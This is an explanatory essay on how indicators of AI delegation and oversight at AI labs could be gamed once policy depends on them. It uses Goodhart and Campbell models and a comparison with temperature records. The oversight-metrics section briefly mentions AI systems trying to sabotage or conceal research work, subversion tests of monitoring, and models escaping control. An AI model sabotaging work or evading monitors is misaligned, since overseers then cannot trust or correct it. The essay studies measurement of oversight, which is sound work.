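# How official indicators of AI delegation and oversight are gamed once policy depends on them

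## What the indicators measure, and the laws of Campbell and Goodhart

An official AI indicator is a number about artificial intelligence that is collected, published or acted on by a regulator or statistical office, or under a law or formal company policy. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development during August, and that more than 90% of the work was at the level "AI collaborates" or higher. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), the company will publish such measures regularly to show outsiders how quickly AI is building the next generation of AI.

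Interest in such numbers goes back to a 1964 prediction by the computer scientist I. J. Good that the first smarter-than-human machine would bring an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a split among observers today: some see the use of AI in AI research as the start of the feedback loop Good had in mind, while others see it as fairly mundane tool use. Benchmarks will not settle this disagreement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the direct evidence is inside the companies.

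So outsiders rely on what the companies count and report. Two observations from social science, Campbell's law and Goodhart's law, predict that once rules, penalties or reputations depend on a number, people will have reasons to improve it without a matching change in what it is meant to measure. Doing so is called gaming, and it can be fraudulent or lawful.

### The scale behind the 26%

Anthropic borrowed its categories from the research group Epoch AI, which had proposed them in June in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks, and economists use it to track automation. Its entry for computer researchers is too vague to help here (one listed task is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software). Epoch AI therefore split AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, such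 as watching a training run for signs of failure, and rated each task from 0 to 5.

| Rating | Label | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
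| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI's staff assigned the original ratings by their own judgment, which they called "quite subjective", and invited others to find better methods. Anthropic had its own models rate its work on the scale, according to *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* (September 2026). Anthropic put the share of this work that Claude led in February at under 1%.

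The 26% is therefore a self-report, meaning a figure produced by the party whose conduct it describes, and here the product being described also did the grading. The figure could still be accurate, since it is hard to attribute a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months to generous grading alone. But an outsider cannot tell how much lower it would be with a stricter rater. The boundary between scores is also vague, since "large chunks" of a task earn a 3 and "most" of it earns a 4. Over 90% of the work scored 3 or above, so a slightly different reading of those words could change the headline figure substantially.

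The word "leads" also implies less supervision than it seems to. A person has to approve the output, but Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the definition does not require that person to understand it. The presence of a human supervisor separates a 4 from a 5, regardless of how much the supervisor understands.

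### Delegation and oversight

The 26% is a delegation indicator, which measures how much work or decision-making AI does. An oversight indicator measures how much people check, understand or can stop what AI does, for instance the share of AI outputs that a person reviewed. Companies often combine the two in one claim. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. That statement gives no figure for oversight, and "approve" could mean anything from an hour's reading to one click.

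OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, measures delegation differently. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, complete the research tasks staff give them without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The success rate varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

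Anthropic's 26% is a share of all its research and development, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on the tasks its researchers chose to delegate, so comparing the two doesn't show that OpenAI has automated more. If OpenAI's researchers start delegating harder problems, their success rate falls while delegation rises. If they delegate only what the agents are sure to manage, the rate climbs toward 100% and barely measures how much of the research AI does.

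Both companies have released less about oversight. Bodkin and colleagues reviewed the companies' published metrics and found none that measures whether staff understand the work. The closest is OpenAI's record of how often a person had to intervene in an agent's task, but it does not distinguish a researcher who read the code and spotted a flaw from one who saw a bad result and told the agent to try again.

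### Fourteen proposed metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) is the fullest attempt to say what companies should count. It proposes fourteen metrics for AI R&D automation, which is the use of AI to carry out the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. The metrics cover the extent of this automation and its effects on AI progress and oversight, and several serve more than one purpose.

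Some metrics for the extent of automation measure what AI could do, using its scores on research tasks and trials that compare AI alone with people alone and with mixed teams. Others measure what happens inside a company. Staff surveys record how researchers use AI and how much it is used in high-stakes decisions, such as which training runs to start, and time-tracking software records how researchers spend their hours. Accounts and personnel records show the number of researchers, how computing power is divided between activities, and the capital share, which is spending on computing as a percentage of all AI research spending. A permission list states which actions AI systems may take and how much human approval each needs.

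The central metric for progress is compute efficiency, the yearly percentage cut in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Chan and colleagues also want several other metrics split between safety research and research that makes models more capable, because automation could speed up capabilities research more.

The oversight metrics rest on a distinction that matters for everything an oversight indicator can claim. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They then separate three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight achieved is how much it gets. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply it: expertise, staff hours, monitoring tools. The quantity they care about is the difference between the first two:

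oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The formula omits capacity because a company can have skilled reviewers and still decide that review takes too much time. People also disagree about how much oversight is enough, so Chan and colleagues track changes in demand rather than its absolute level.

The formula shows why a count of reviews can mislead even when no one is dishonest. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 AI-written changes a month, and a year later check 2,000 a month with the same care. Oversight achieved has doubled, but the gap has still widened if AI now writes ten times as many changes or if each change carries higher stakes.

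Tests for misaligned behaviour and counts of incidents in which AI systems tried to sabotage or conceal research work help measure demand for oversight. To measure capacity, a company can instruct an AI system to subvert an experiment in a controlled setting and record the percentage of attempts that its monitoring catches. The number of hours spent on review indicates how much oversight was achieved. Only the "oversight effectiveness retrospective" tracks the gap directly. For this metric, the company tags AI-generated outputs by how much review they received and later calculates the proportion of each group that turned out to have defects.

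Chan and colleagues also rank this last metric as the oversight metric that takes companies the most effort. Headcount, computing use and capital share are relatively straightforward, and all three chiefly describe delegation. A regulator who starts with these will learn a good deal about how much work AI does but rather little about whether human oversight is keeping pace with it. Chan and colleagues do not think any single metric is enough, so they recommend reading them together. For example, if AI's role in major decisions and the number of defects both rose, that would be a warning that neither figure gives alone.

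### Three statements about measures under pressure

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate public programmes, set out his law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). It makes separate claims about an indicator and the activity it measures. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to distort the processes it should monitor.

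Campbell's own example shows both the corruption of an indicator and the distortion of the process it measures. American cities judged police departments by their clearance rate, the proportion of reported crimes that the police solve. Drawing on fieldwork by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell described officers who left complaints unrecorded, or recorded them only after solving the case. This corrupted the number but left policing largely unchanged. Officers also raised the rate by offering burglars lighter sentences the more unsolved burglaries they confessed to. These bargains changed the administration of justice itself by rewarding the most prolific offenders, and Skolnick suspected that some suspects confessed to crimes they had not committed.

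Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The regularity he had in mind linked the stock of money to incomes and interest rates. It had looked stable in the data of the 1960s, and the authorities hoped to use it to steer the growth of money by moving interest rates. In 1971 they lifted the ceilings on bank lending and began to rely on that link. Banks, now free to compete, bid for deposits in new ways, and the broad money stock grew much faster than the equations had predicted. The link could fail in this way even if the money figures were entirely accurate.

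The wording that most people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from a 1997 essay by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin and illustrated it with degree classes. The more an upper second becomes the expected result, the less an employer can learn from it about any one graduate. Campbell described a tendency that grows with use, and Goodhart described a tendency to collapse. Strathern's version is broader than either and states the failure as certain, without giving a mechanism.

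To see the differences, suppose a regulator began to penalise AI companies whose staff review too small a share of AI-written code.

- A company might log a one-second approval as a review. This is token review, human approval that goes on record as oversight but involves little or no examination, and it falls under Campbell's claim about the number.
- Another might move its best engineers off the few dangerous changes and onto thousands of trivial ones. The share of code reviewed would truly rise and oversight would get worse, which is Campbell's claim about the process.
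- Before the rule, a high review share may have gone along with few undetected faults, because careful companies chose to review more. After the rule every company reviews a lot, the careless ones included, and the old correlation fails. That is Goodhart's case, and every reported figure in it could be true.
- In the end all companies might report 100%, and the number would no longer tell them apart, as with Strathern's degree classes.

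The distinction matters in practice because an auditor with access to the logs could catch the one-second approvals, but auditing the figures will not restore a correlation that no longer holds.

### How an AI number becomes a target

Under these laws, a target is an indicator whose value brings someone a reward, a penalty, a duty or a reputation. It need not involve the state. A manager can create one by setting a goal, as firms do when they rank employees by how many tokens (the units of text that AI models process) they use. Companies also set goals for themselves. In 2025 OpenAI set itself the goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in that month it announced that, by its own assessment, it had one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the milestone as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks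 under human direction.

Public comparison can also put pressure on an indicator. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and people are likely to rank companies that report such similar figures. Investors read these figures too. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) that Anthropic put that figure in a securities filing, where US law holds a company responsible for material misstatements.

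Companies can have reasons to understate an indicator as well as to inflate it. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong results on research tasks for marketing and recruiting, and to leave out weak ones. They also note that AI systems that outperform people could make the public afraid of unemployment or of losing control. A high delegation figure may therefore alarm legislators even if it pleases shareholders.

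The law supplies thresholds and reporting duties. A threshold is a value at which a duty, penalty or restriction begins, and AI law already has one for the amount of computation used to train a model. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a number that measures neither delegation nor oversight. Anthropic's company policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which the company said in November 2026 it had met, but this threshold concerns the overall pace of progress. Bodkin and colleagues found no level of the automation metrics published by Anthropic and OpenAI at which either company had proposed to limit anything. Researchers doubt that a good threshold exists. In a survey of 25 of them by Field, Douglas and Krueger, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, one said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes"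 from the danger it should mark.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, including some in which a model escapes control, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A count of these incidents is probably the closest thing in American law to an oversight indicator backed by a penalty. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's implementation of the law to matter well beyond the state. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad federal duty on developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour to the public.

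Only Anthropic's reputation depends on the 26% figure. No statute required the company to publish it, and no penalty depends on its value. The same is true of OpenAI's success rates. The fourteen metrics of Chan and colleagues are recommendations, although they suggest reporting four of them confidentially to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, computing use and capital share.

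Several proposals would change this. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported in September on a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that Congress legislate transparency about automated research. In late October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, covered a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, that would give the federal government more information about AI's role in developing new models.

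ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, had set out such a duty in detail in August. The duty would apply to developers that train models with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential reports every quarter, plus an extra report within four business days of any material change, much as listed companies file 10-Q and 8-K forms with the US securities regulator. The core of each filing would be figures that an examiner can audit, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Companies' own estimates, such as how many researcher-hours AI has replaced, would only supplement these figures.

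In their filings, companies would also report the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined and assess whether that review was meaningful. The assessment would cover whether people can and do intervene before an output enters the research, whether the volume and speed of outputs leave enough time to evaluate them properly, whether supervisors have the information they need, and whether the review rules keep people in material control.

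ARI presents the blueprint as a signal of its legislative intent. None of it is in force, so no company has to file anything under it. The measurements may not be ready either. In June, OpenAI published its own plan for federal legislation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the plan's main requirements rested on tools that did not yet exist, including metrics for recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI speeds up its own development. Chan and colleagues had published candidate metrics three months earlier, so the missing pieces were presumably agreement on them and experience using them.

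ARI does try to reduce the pressure on companies to distort the figures. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements and missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone, and they could correct honest mistakes without punishment. Yet the findings from a filing could lead to stricter reporting duties for the company, affect judgments about whether it had followed its own safety framework, and inform the next round of federal standards. So even without the threat of a fine, a company that had to report a sharp rise in autonomous work, or a fall in the share that people examine, would still have good reason to want different figures.

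## Why attaching consequences to a number makes it less informative

A company that wants its figures to look different can falsify them, change what it counts, or change how it operates. But a figure can mislead a regulator even when the company does none of these things. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a proxy (what someone measures) can diverge from a goal (what they care about): regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can occur at once, but each has a different remedy.

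### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. Suppose a regulator can inspect only a few AI companies and picks those that report delegating the largest share of their work to AI. Each report is the true share plus an unintentional error, so companies reach the top of the list partly because they delegate a lot and partly because their errors happened to be upward. Suppose also that true shares have a standard deviation of 10 points, errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, and both follow a bell curve. If a company reports a share 20 points above the average, its true share will typically be 16 points above the average, because true differences make up only 10²/(10² + 5²), or 80%, of the variance in the reports.

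This happens even if nobody reacts to the number. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes it as the easiest variant to overcome, using Bayes' rule. These views are compatible because a regulator who knows how large the errors tend to be can adjust high reports downward and be right on average, but still won't know which company's error was large.

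Pressure can also push a number outside the range anyone has studied, a problem called extremal Goodhart. Suppose AI finishes its share of the research in almost no time, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then runs 1/(1 − share) times as fast, which is 1.11 times at 10% delegation and 1.25 times at 20%. A forecaster who drew a straight line through those two points would expect research to go about 2.2 times as fast at 90% delegation, but the formula gives 10 times. In other cases the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as it might once no person chooses which experiments to run.

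In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the indicator and the outcome. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives the example that students who sit near the front of a class tend to get better grades. If the teacher moves the weakest students forward, the pattern will probably disappear. Similarly, a regulator might notice that AI companies with low delegation have fewer accidents, and cap delegation at 30%. If cautious managers caused both the low delegation and the good safety record, the cap would reduce delegation at reckless companies without making their managers more cautious.

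Adversarial Goodhart involves people who have their own goals and know how the regulator will use the number. Suppose a company faces new duties once AI "leads" a certain share of its research. It could have an employee approve every intermediate step, so that the work counts as "collaborates" on Epoch AI's scale, and change nothing else. Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law in this category. Rewards can also increase the problem they are meant to reduce. In an interview for the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), neuroscientist Oliver Braganza described how French authorities in colonial Hanoi paid residents for rat tails. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents set up rat farms.

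### A model of hidden delegation

Gaming doesn't always destroy information, and a small model based on *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows when it does. The paper studies decisions such as lending by credit score, where people can alter the data used to judge them. In its framework, each person has a "natural action", which is what they would do with no incentive to manipulate the data, and a "gaming ability", which determines how far they shift the data when they have such an incentive. The decision-maker sees only the combined result.

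Now take a company that wants to look less automated than it is. Its true delegation share is t, it hides m percentage points, and it reports

r = t − m

Each hidden point is worth s to the company, perhaps because a lower figure postpones an expensive duty. Hiding m points costs (c/2)m², so each point is harder to hide than the one before: a generous reading of a definition might cover the first few, while later ones could require altered records. The company chooses m to make sm − (c/2)m² as large as possible. One more hidden point brings in s and costs cm, so the company stops where the two are equal:

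m = s/c

If c is the same for every company and the regulator knows both s and c, the regulator can add s/c to each report and recover t exactly, so the hiding loses no information. Companies would still hide the points, because a company that reported honestly would get the same correction and look more automated than it was.

Reports become less informative when c differs between companies and the regulator can't see each company's c. One company may have looser records, cleverer lawyers or fewer scruples than another. Suppose, for illustration, that t has a standard deviation of 10 points, and that 1/c is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chance and independently of t. At s = 20, some companies hide 10 points and others hide 30, so a report of 40% could come from a company at 50% or one at 70%. If the regulator adds back the average of 20 points, it will estimate 60% for both companies and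 be wrong about each by 10 points.

The share of the variance in t that a straight-line estimate from the reports can explain is

R² = Var(t) / (Var(t) + s² × Var(1/c)) = 100 / (100 + 0.25s²)

| Gain per hidden point | Points hidden if 1/c = 0.5 | Points hidden if 1/c = 1.5 | Variance in t explained | Typical error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 points |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 80% | 4.5 points |
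| 20 | 10 | 30 | 50% | 7.1 points |
| 20, with an expected penalty of 10 | 5 | 15 | 80% | 4.5 points |

The last row adds a 25% chance of detection and a fine of 40 for each hidden point. The expected penalty is 10 per point, which cuts the net gain from 20 to 10. Every company hides half as much, and the reports become as accurate as they were at the lower stakes. This works only if the fine grows with the amount hidden, because in this model a flat fine either stops a company from hiding anything or doesn't change how much it hides. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured s or c for an AI company, but independent checks on factory pollution in India have reduced misreporting.

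The result also depends on ease of hiding being unrelated to delegation. Suppose instead that the companies with 1/c = 1.5 delegate 10 points more on average than the others, with the overall spread of t unchanged. This is plausible if companies that automate heavily also have more complicated records. Companies that delegate more then also tend to hide more, and at s = 20 the reports explain only 25% of the variance. If the companies with 1/c = 1.5 delegate 10 points less, the figure is 75%, because gaming exaggerates a real difference. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) notes that manipulation can even improve a prediction if the ease of manipulating is related to the outcome.

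A regulator can also reduce gaming by making less depend on the number. Frankel and Kartik work through an example in which a decision-maker first responds one-for-one to the data, as if nobody would manipulate them. People then do, so the decision-maker re-estimates how informative the data are and adjusts the response, and people adjust in turn. They settle at a response of about 0.68 for each one-unit change in the data. But decisions are most accurate when the decision-maker commits to a weaker response of about 0.59. Weakening the response slightly from 0.68 loses very little information and reduces manipulation of the data.

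That commitment is hard to keep. Once the weaker response has made the data more trustworthy, the decision-maker will be tempted to raise the response to about 0.74, and people who expect this will go back to manipulating. For AI indicators, this suggests that a regulator should let a self-reported delegation share affect a company's duties a little less than the evidence seems to justify, and say so in advance. ARI's proposal that a truthful disclosure should never by itself bring a penalty would have a similar effect, since it lowers s.

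### Pressure in two directions

So far we have assumed that the company wants a low number, as it might if its main audience were regulators or the public. When investors or managers reward a high number, s is negative. A company can face both pressures at once.

Sometimes almost any result is awkward for the company involved. In the trials that Chan and colleagues propose, a clear win for mixed teams of people and AI could undermine a company's marketing claims about its AI agents, while a win for AI alone could alarm the public. So the results a company is tempted to withhold depend on which audience it is more worried about that year.

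When a company has to give everyone the same number, the pressures to understate and overstate it partly cancel, but this doesn't make comparisons between companies reliable. In the model, suppose misreporting is equally easy for every company (c = 1), but half gain 10 from every point they hide and the other half gain 10 from every point they add. The industry average is exactly right, but every company's figure is wrong by 10 points, and the reports again explain only 50% of the variance. A forecaster could use these figures to estimate the industry's overall level of automation, but a regulator would do badly using them to find the most automated company.

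A company can impress investors and reassure legislators without lying by giving them different numbers. It can tell investors what share of its code AI writes, and tell legislators what share of research decisions AI makes without approval, which may sound small.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, find that showing people's actions to more observers can leave the existing observers less well informed, because it raises the stakes. If a company reports its delegation share confidentially to a regulator and the government later publishes it, investors will start to care about the figure too. The regulator may then learn less from it, although publication might still be worthwhile because outsiders can spot errors.

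Regulators, investors and the public all want to see people catch a high share of an AI system's mistakes, and hardly anyone outside the company rewards a low detection rate. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong rates to share them selectively. The main restraint on overstating oversight is therefore the consequences of being caught, whereas a company that overstates its delegation also risks alarming its regulator.

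### When effort follows the number

In the reporting model, the true value of t never changes, so the only loss is information. Campbell's second claim was that indicators also distort the activity they measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of this distortion. It begins with the controversy over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills on the test.

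In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker can move attention freely between tasks. In one of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes a renovation on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and is happy to divide that work as the owner asks. Once the owner offers a bonus for speed, only time spent on speed earns extra money, so the builder puts all their attention there. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best bonus is zero, even for a builder who doesn't mind taking financial risks.

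A target for the number of reviews could draw engineers away from the few dangerous changes, even if every review they log is genuine, because an afternoon spent working out what one change does adds only one review to the count.

It is less clear how strongly routine review and close study compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if doing more of one activity makes the other easier, the case for rewarding the measurable one becomes stronger. Engineers also learn how a system works by reviewing its code. A review target could therefore improve their understanding if they read the changes properly, and weaken it if the volume forces them to skim.

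The available evidence suggests that reviewers' attention is already scarce. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that code output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. The rate was far lower still for automated accounts. No regulator was setting targets for these projects, so this is not evidence of gaming, and comments are only a rough measure of how carefully people read the code. But the findings do suggest that reviewers would have little spare time to meet a review target.

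Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this shortage to get worse. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep cutting the cost of automating a task, while human time limits how cheaply people can verify the result. Companies then have private incentives to use unchecked work, and measured activity rises as hidden problems accumulate. Their argument is theoretical, and better checking tools would weaken it. But if it is right, a count of completed work will become a poorer guide to useful work as AI improves, even if no target is attached to the count.

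Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies besides measuring everything. An employer can encourage an unmeasurable task by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. For an AI company, this could mean paying researchers less for the volume of work their agents produce, instead of paying them more for each review. The employer can also put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another. One team could clear routine changes against a numerical target while another investigates risky changes without a quota.

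### When optimising a proxy does no harm

Strathern's claim that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target is too strong as a general rule. Braganza describes a "pressure" that pushes a measure away from its goal without necessarily making it useless. He names competition as one limit on this pressure, because a firm whose internal targets led it to make unusable products would not survive. Governments have also had mixed results with targets. Waiting-time targets shortened real waits at English hospitals, but some hospitals manipulated their figures.

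Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, set out mathematical conditions for different degrees of failure. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal. They represent increasing optimisation by looking only at cases where M exceeds a cut-off m, and raising m.

The outcome depends mostly on how often values far from the average occur. They are extremely rare under a bell curve, which has light tails, and much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution.

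| Outcome | Effect on the goal as the cut-off rises | A case in which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal; light-tailed, independent error |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, but its correlation with the proxy falls to zero | Goal and error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal; heavy-tailed, independent error |
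| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal; heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is low |

In the benign case, the average value of the goal above a high cut-off is approximately

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / Var(M)

With independent errors and standard deviations of 10 for the goal and 5 for the error, this comes to 0.8m. Selecting for a higher proxy still yields a higher goal, though less than one-for-one. The proxy can no longer rank the cases at the very top, where the remaining differences in M are weak evidence of differences in G. When errors are negatively correlated with the goal, the requirement that the goal vary more than the error keeps the numerator positive, so selecting for a higher proxy can't lower the goal.

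In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case, with one setting for the error's tail, each doubling of the cut-off divides the goal's expected value by four. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), an earlier paper by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, reached a similar conclusion by a different test. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the proxy's top values.

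A regulator can look for these conditions. Suppose a company ranks its teams by how many research tasks their AI agents complete. If the errors are small miscounts, the teams with the highest counts will still be productive ones. But if a team can have an agent split one job into a million trivial tasks, the errors have a heavy tail, and teams that do this will fill the top of the ranking. If the splitting also takes time away from real research, the highest counts could belong to the least productive teams. A percentage is less exposed to this problem than a raw count, since no team can report more than 100%.

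Majka and El-Mhamdi leave out deliberate manipulation of the proxy. They take the relationship between goal and error as given, whereas in the reporting model a higher s makes the errors larger and more varied. If a regulator found only small, harmless errors in figures that companies had volunteered, it could not assume that the errors would stay small and harmless once the same figures determined the companies' legal duties.

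## Why global temperature is hard to fake and reported AI use is not

Measurements do not always become less accurate when the stakes rise. Global mean surface temperature has mattered politically for decades, and since 2015 the Paris Agreement has committed governments to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Many people would like the figure to be higher or lower, yet separate teams keep getting nearly the same result, including one that set out to test critics' objections to the record. A company's report of how much of its research AI leads has no such protection, because people produce the two numbers differently.

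### From thermometers to a global average

Several groups calculate the global average temperature from thermometer readings. One of them, Berkeley Earth, is a non-profit organisation in California. Its *Global Temperature Report for 2025* drew on 21,765 weather stations for that year, plus 14.6 million measurements that ships and buoys took at sea.

Analysts compare each station's readings with its own past, because a plain average would fall whenever a new station opened on a cold mountaintop. If a station averaged 10.0°C over a baseline period and 11.2°C this year, its departure from the baseline, or anomaly, is +1.2°C. NASA's *This is How Scientists Measure Global Temperature* explains that anomalies are highly correlated at stations up to 800 miles apart, because large weather systems cover such distances. Anomalies are also much more certain than absolute temperatures. The World Meteorological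 Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, estimated the average global temperature for 2025 at 15.08°C, give or take about 0.5°C. WMO (2026) put the departure from pre-industrial levels at 1.44°C, give or take 0.13°C.

Next, analysts correct for changes in how temperature was measured. In *Adjustment of climate data over time*, the Royal Statistical Society (RSS) describes a station in Port Lincoln, South Australia, that moved from the coastal town to a cooler airport inland. Joining the two records without a correction would show a cooling that never happened. Weather services normally run the old and new sites side by side for a few years and use the difference to correct the record, while keeping the original readings. Analysts also look for undocumented changes. If one station's readings jump and its neighbours' do not, the cause is probably a new instrument or site.

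Critics attack these corrections most, and a newspaper columnist called them "the greatest scientific scandal in history". *How data adjustments affect global temperature records* (Hausfather, 2017) compares the raw and corrected data. From 1880 to 2016, warming is over 20% slower in the corrected record than in the raw one, mainly because sailors once measured sea temperature using buckets of water, which changed temperature as it was hauled up to the deck. Since 1970, the corrections have increased the measured rate of warming, but only by about 4%.

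Analysts divide the globe into a grid, average the anomalies in each cell and weight the cells by area, so that a region doesn't count for more just because it has more stations. They use nearby stations to estimate cells that have no data.

Several groups do all this separately. Seven of them put 2025 between 1.33°C and 1.53°C above pre-industrial levels, according to the Climatic Research Unit's *Global Temperature 2025*. Most of that disagreement is about the nineteenth century, when measurements were sparse. WMO combines eight datasets by comparing each with the well-measured years 1981–2010, then adding 0.69°C (±0.12°C) for the warming before that. If the errors are independent, disagreement between the datasets about recent temperatures contributes only √(0.13² − 0.12²), or 0.05°C, to the total uncertainty of 0.13°C.

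### A reanalysis that sceptics supported

Around 2010, three groups produced most of the estimates of global temperature. Critics objected that the groups used too few weather stations, relied on badly placed ones, failed to remove the effect of growing cities and corrected the data wrongly. Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his daughter Elizabeth started the Berkeley Earth project to address these concerns. Anthony Watts, who ran a prominent sceptic website, helped the team select stations and said he was "prepared to accept whatever result they produce". The project also took $150,000 from the Charles G. Koch Foundation.

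Its method differed from the older ones. Physics Today's *Earth's land surface temperature trends* (2013) explains that earlier analyses had used at most about 8,000 sites, because they needed long records. The Berkeley team used about 40,000. Where a station's record contained a sudden jump, the team cut it in two and treated the pieces as separate stations, which left about 170,000 fragments. It then described each reading as a sum:

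reading = global average + effect of location + station bias + local weather

A computer searched for the global averages and station biases that minimized the local-weather term overall, because local weather should average out over long periods and large areas.

The result for land closely matched those of the three older groups. Berkeley Earth's *Summary of Findings* estimated that land had warmed by about 0.9°C over 50 years and found that none of the critics' concerns had unduly biased the estimate. Watts broke his promise. According to Carbon Brief's *Sceptics make BEST U-turn as study indicates warming* (2011), he turned against the project after Muller told Congress that early results agreed with the existing record. A recomputation doesn't persuade everyone, but the team published its data and code, so anyone who still thought the answer was wrong could look for the mistake.

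The groups are not fully independent of one another, because they share many of the same station readings, and Berkeley Earth and the British record both use the UK Met Office's ocean data. An error in those ocean data would affect both records. Satellites and weather models provide a further check, and NASA reports that they closely match the surface records.

### Four protections

It is very hard for any one person or organisation to move the global average temperature. Suppose that all 21,765 stations count equally towards land's 29% share of the Earth's surface. Someone who kept one sensor 10°C too warm for a whole year would raise the global average by 0.29 × 10 / 21,765, or about 0.0001°C. Raising it by 0.01°C would take about 75 such sensors, and many of them would be detected by comparison with nearby stations. A remote station counts for more because it represents a larger area.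 According to NASA, the extra heat of the world's cities affects the global figure by only about 0.01°C. In the reporting model from the previous section, the cost of hiding a point would be very high.

By contrast, a company can change its share of AI-led work with a memo, for instance one telling staff to approve each intermediate step.

Temperature is also harder to fake because the people under scrutiny mostly don't control the instruments. Oil companies and car makers don't run the weather stations. Governments are a partial exception, since national weather services collect most of the land readings, and the British record relies largely on those services to correct their own countries' data. A government could falsify its own stations' readings, but it would gain little, because the Paris Agreement does not judge countries by their local temperatures, and the false readings would conflict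 with those from stations across the border. Anthropic, by contrast, did the work, kept the records and supplied the models that rated the work.

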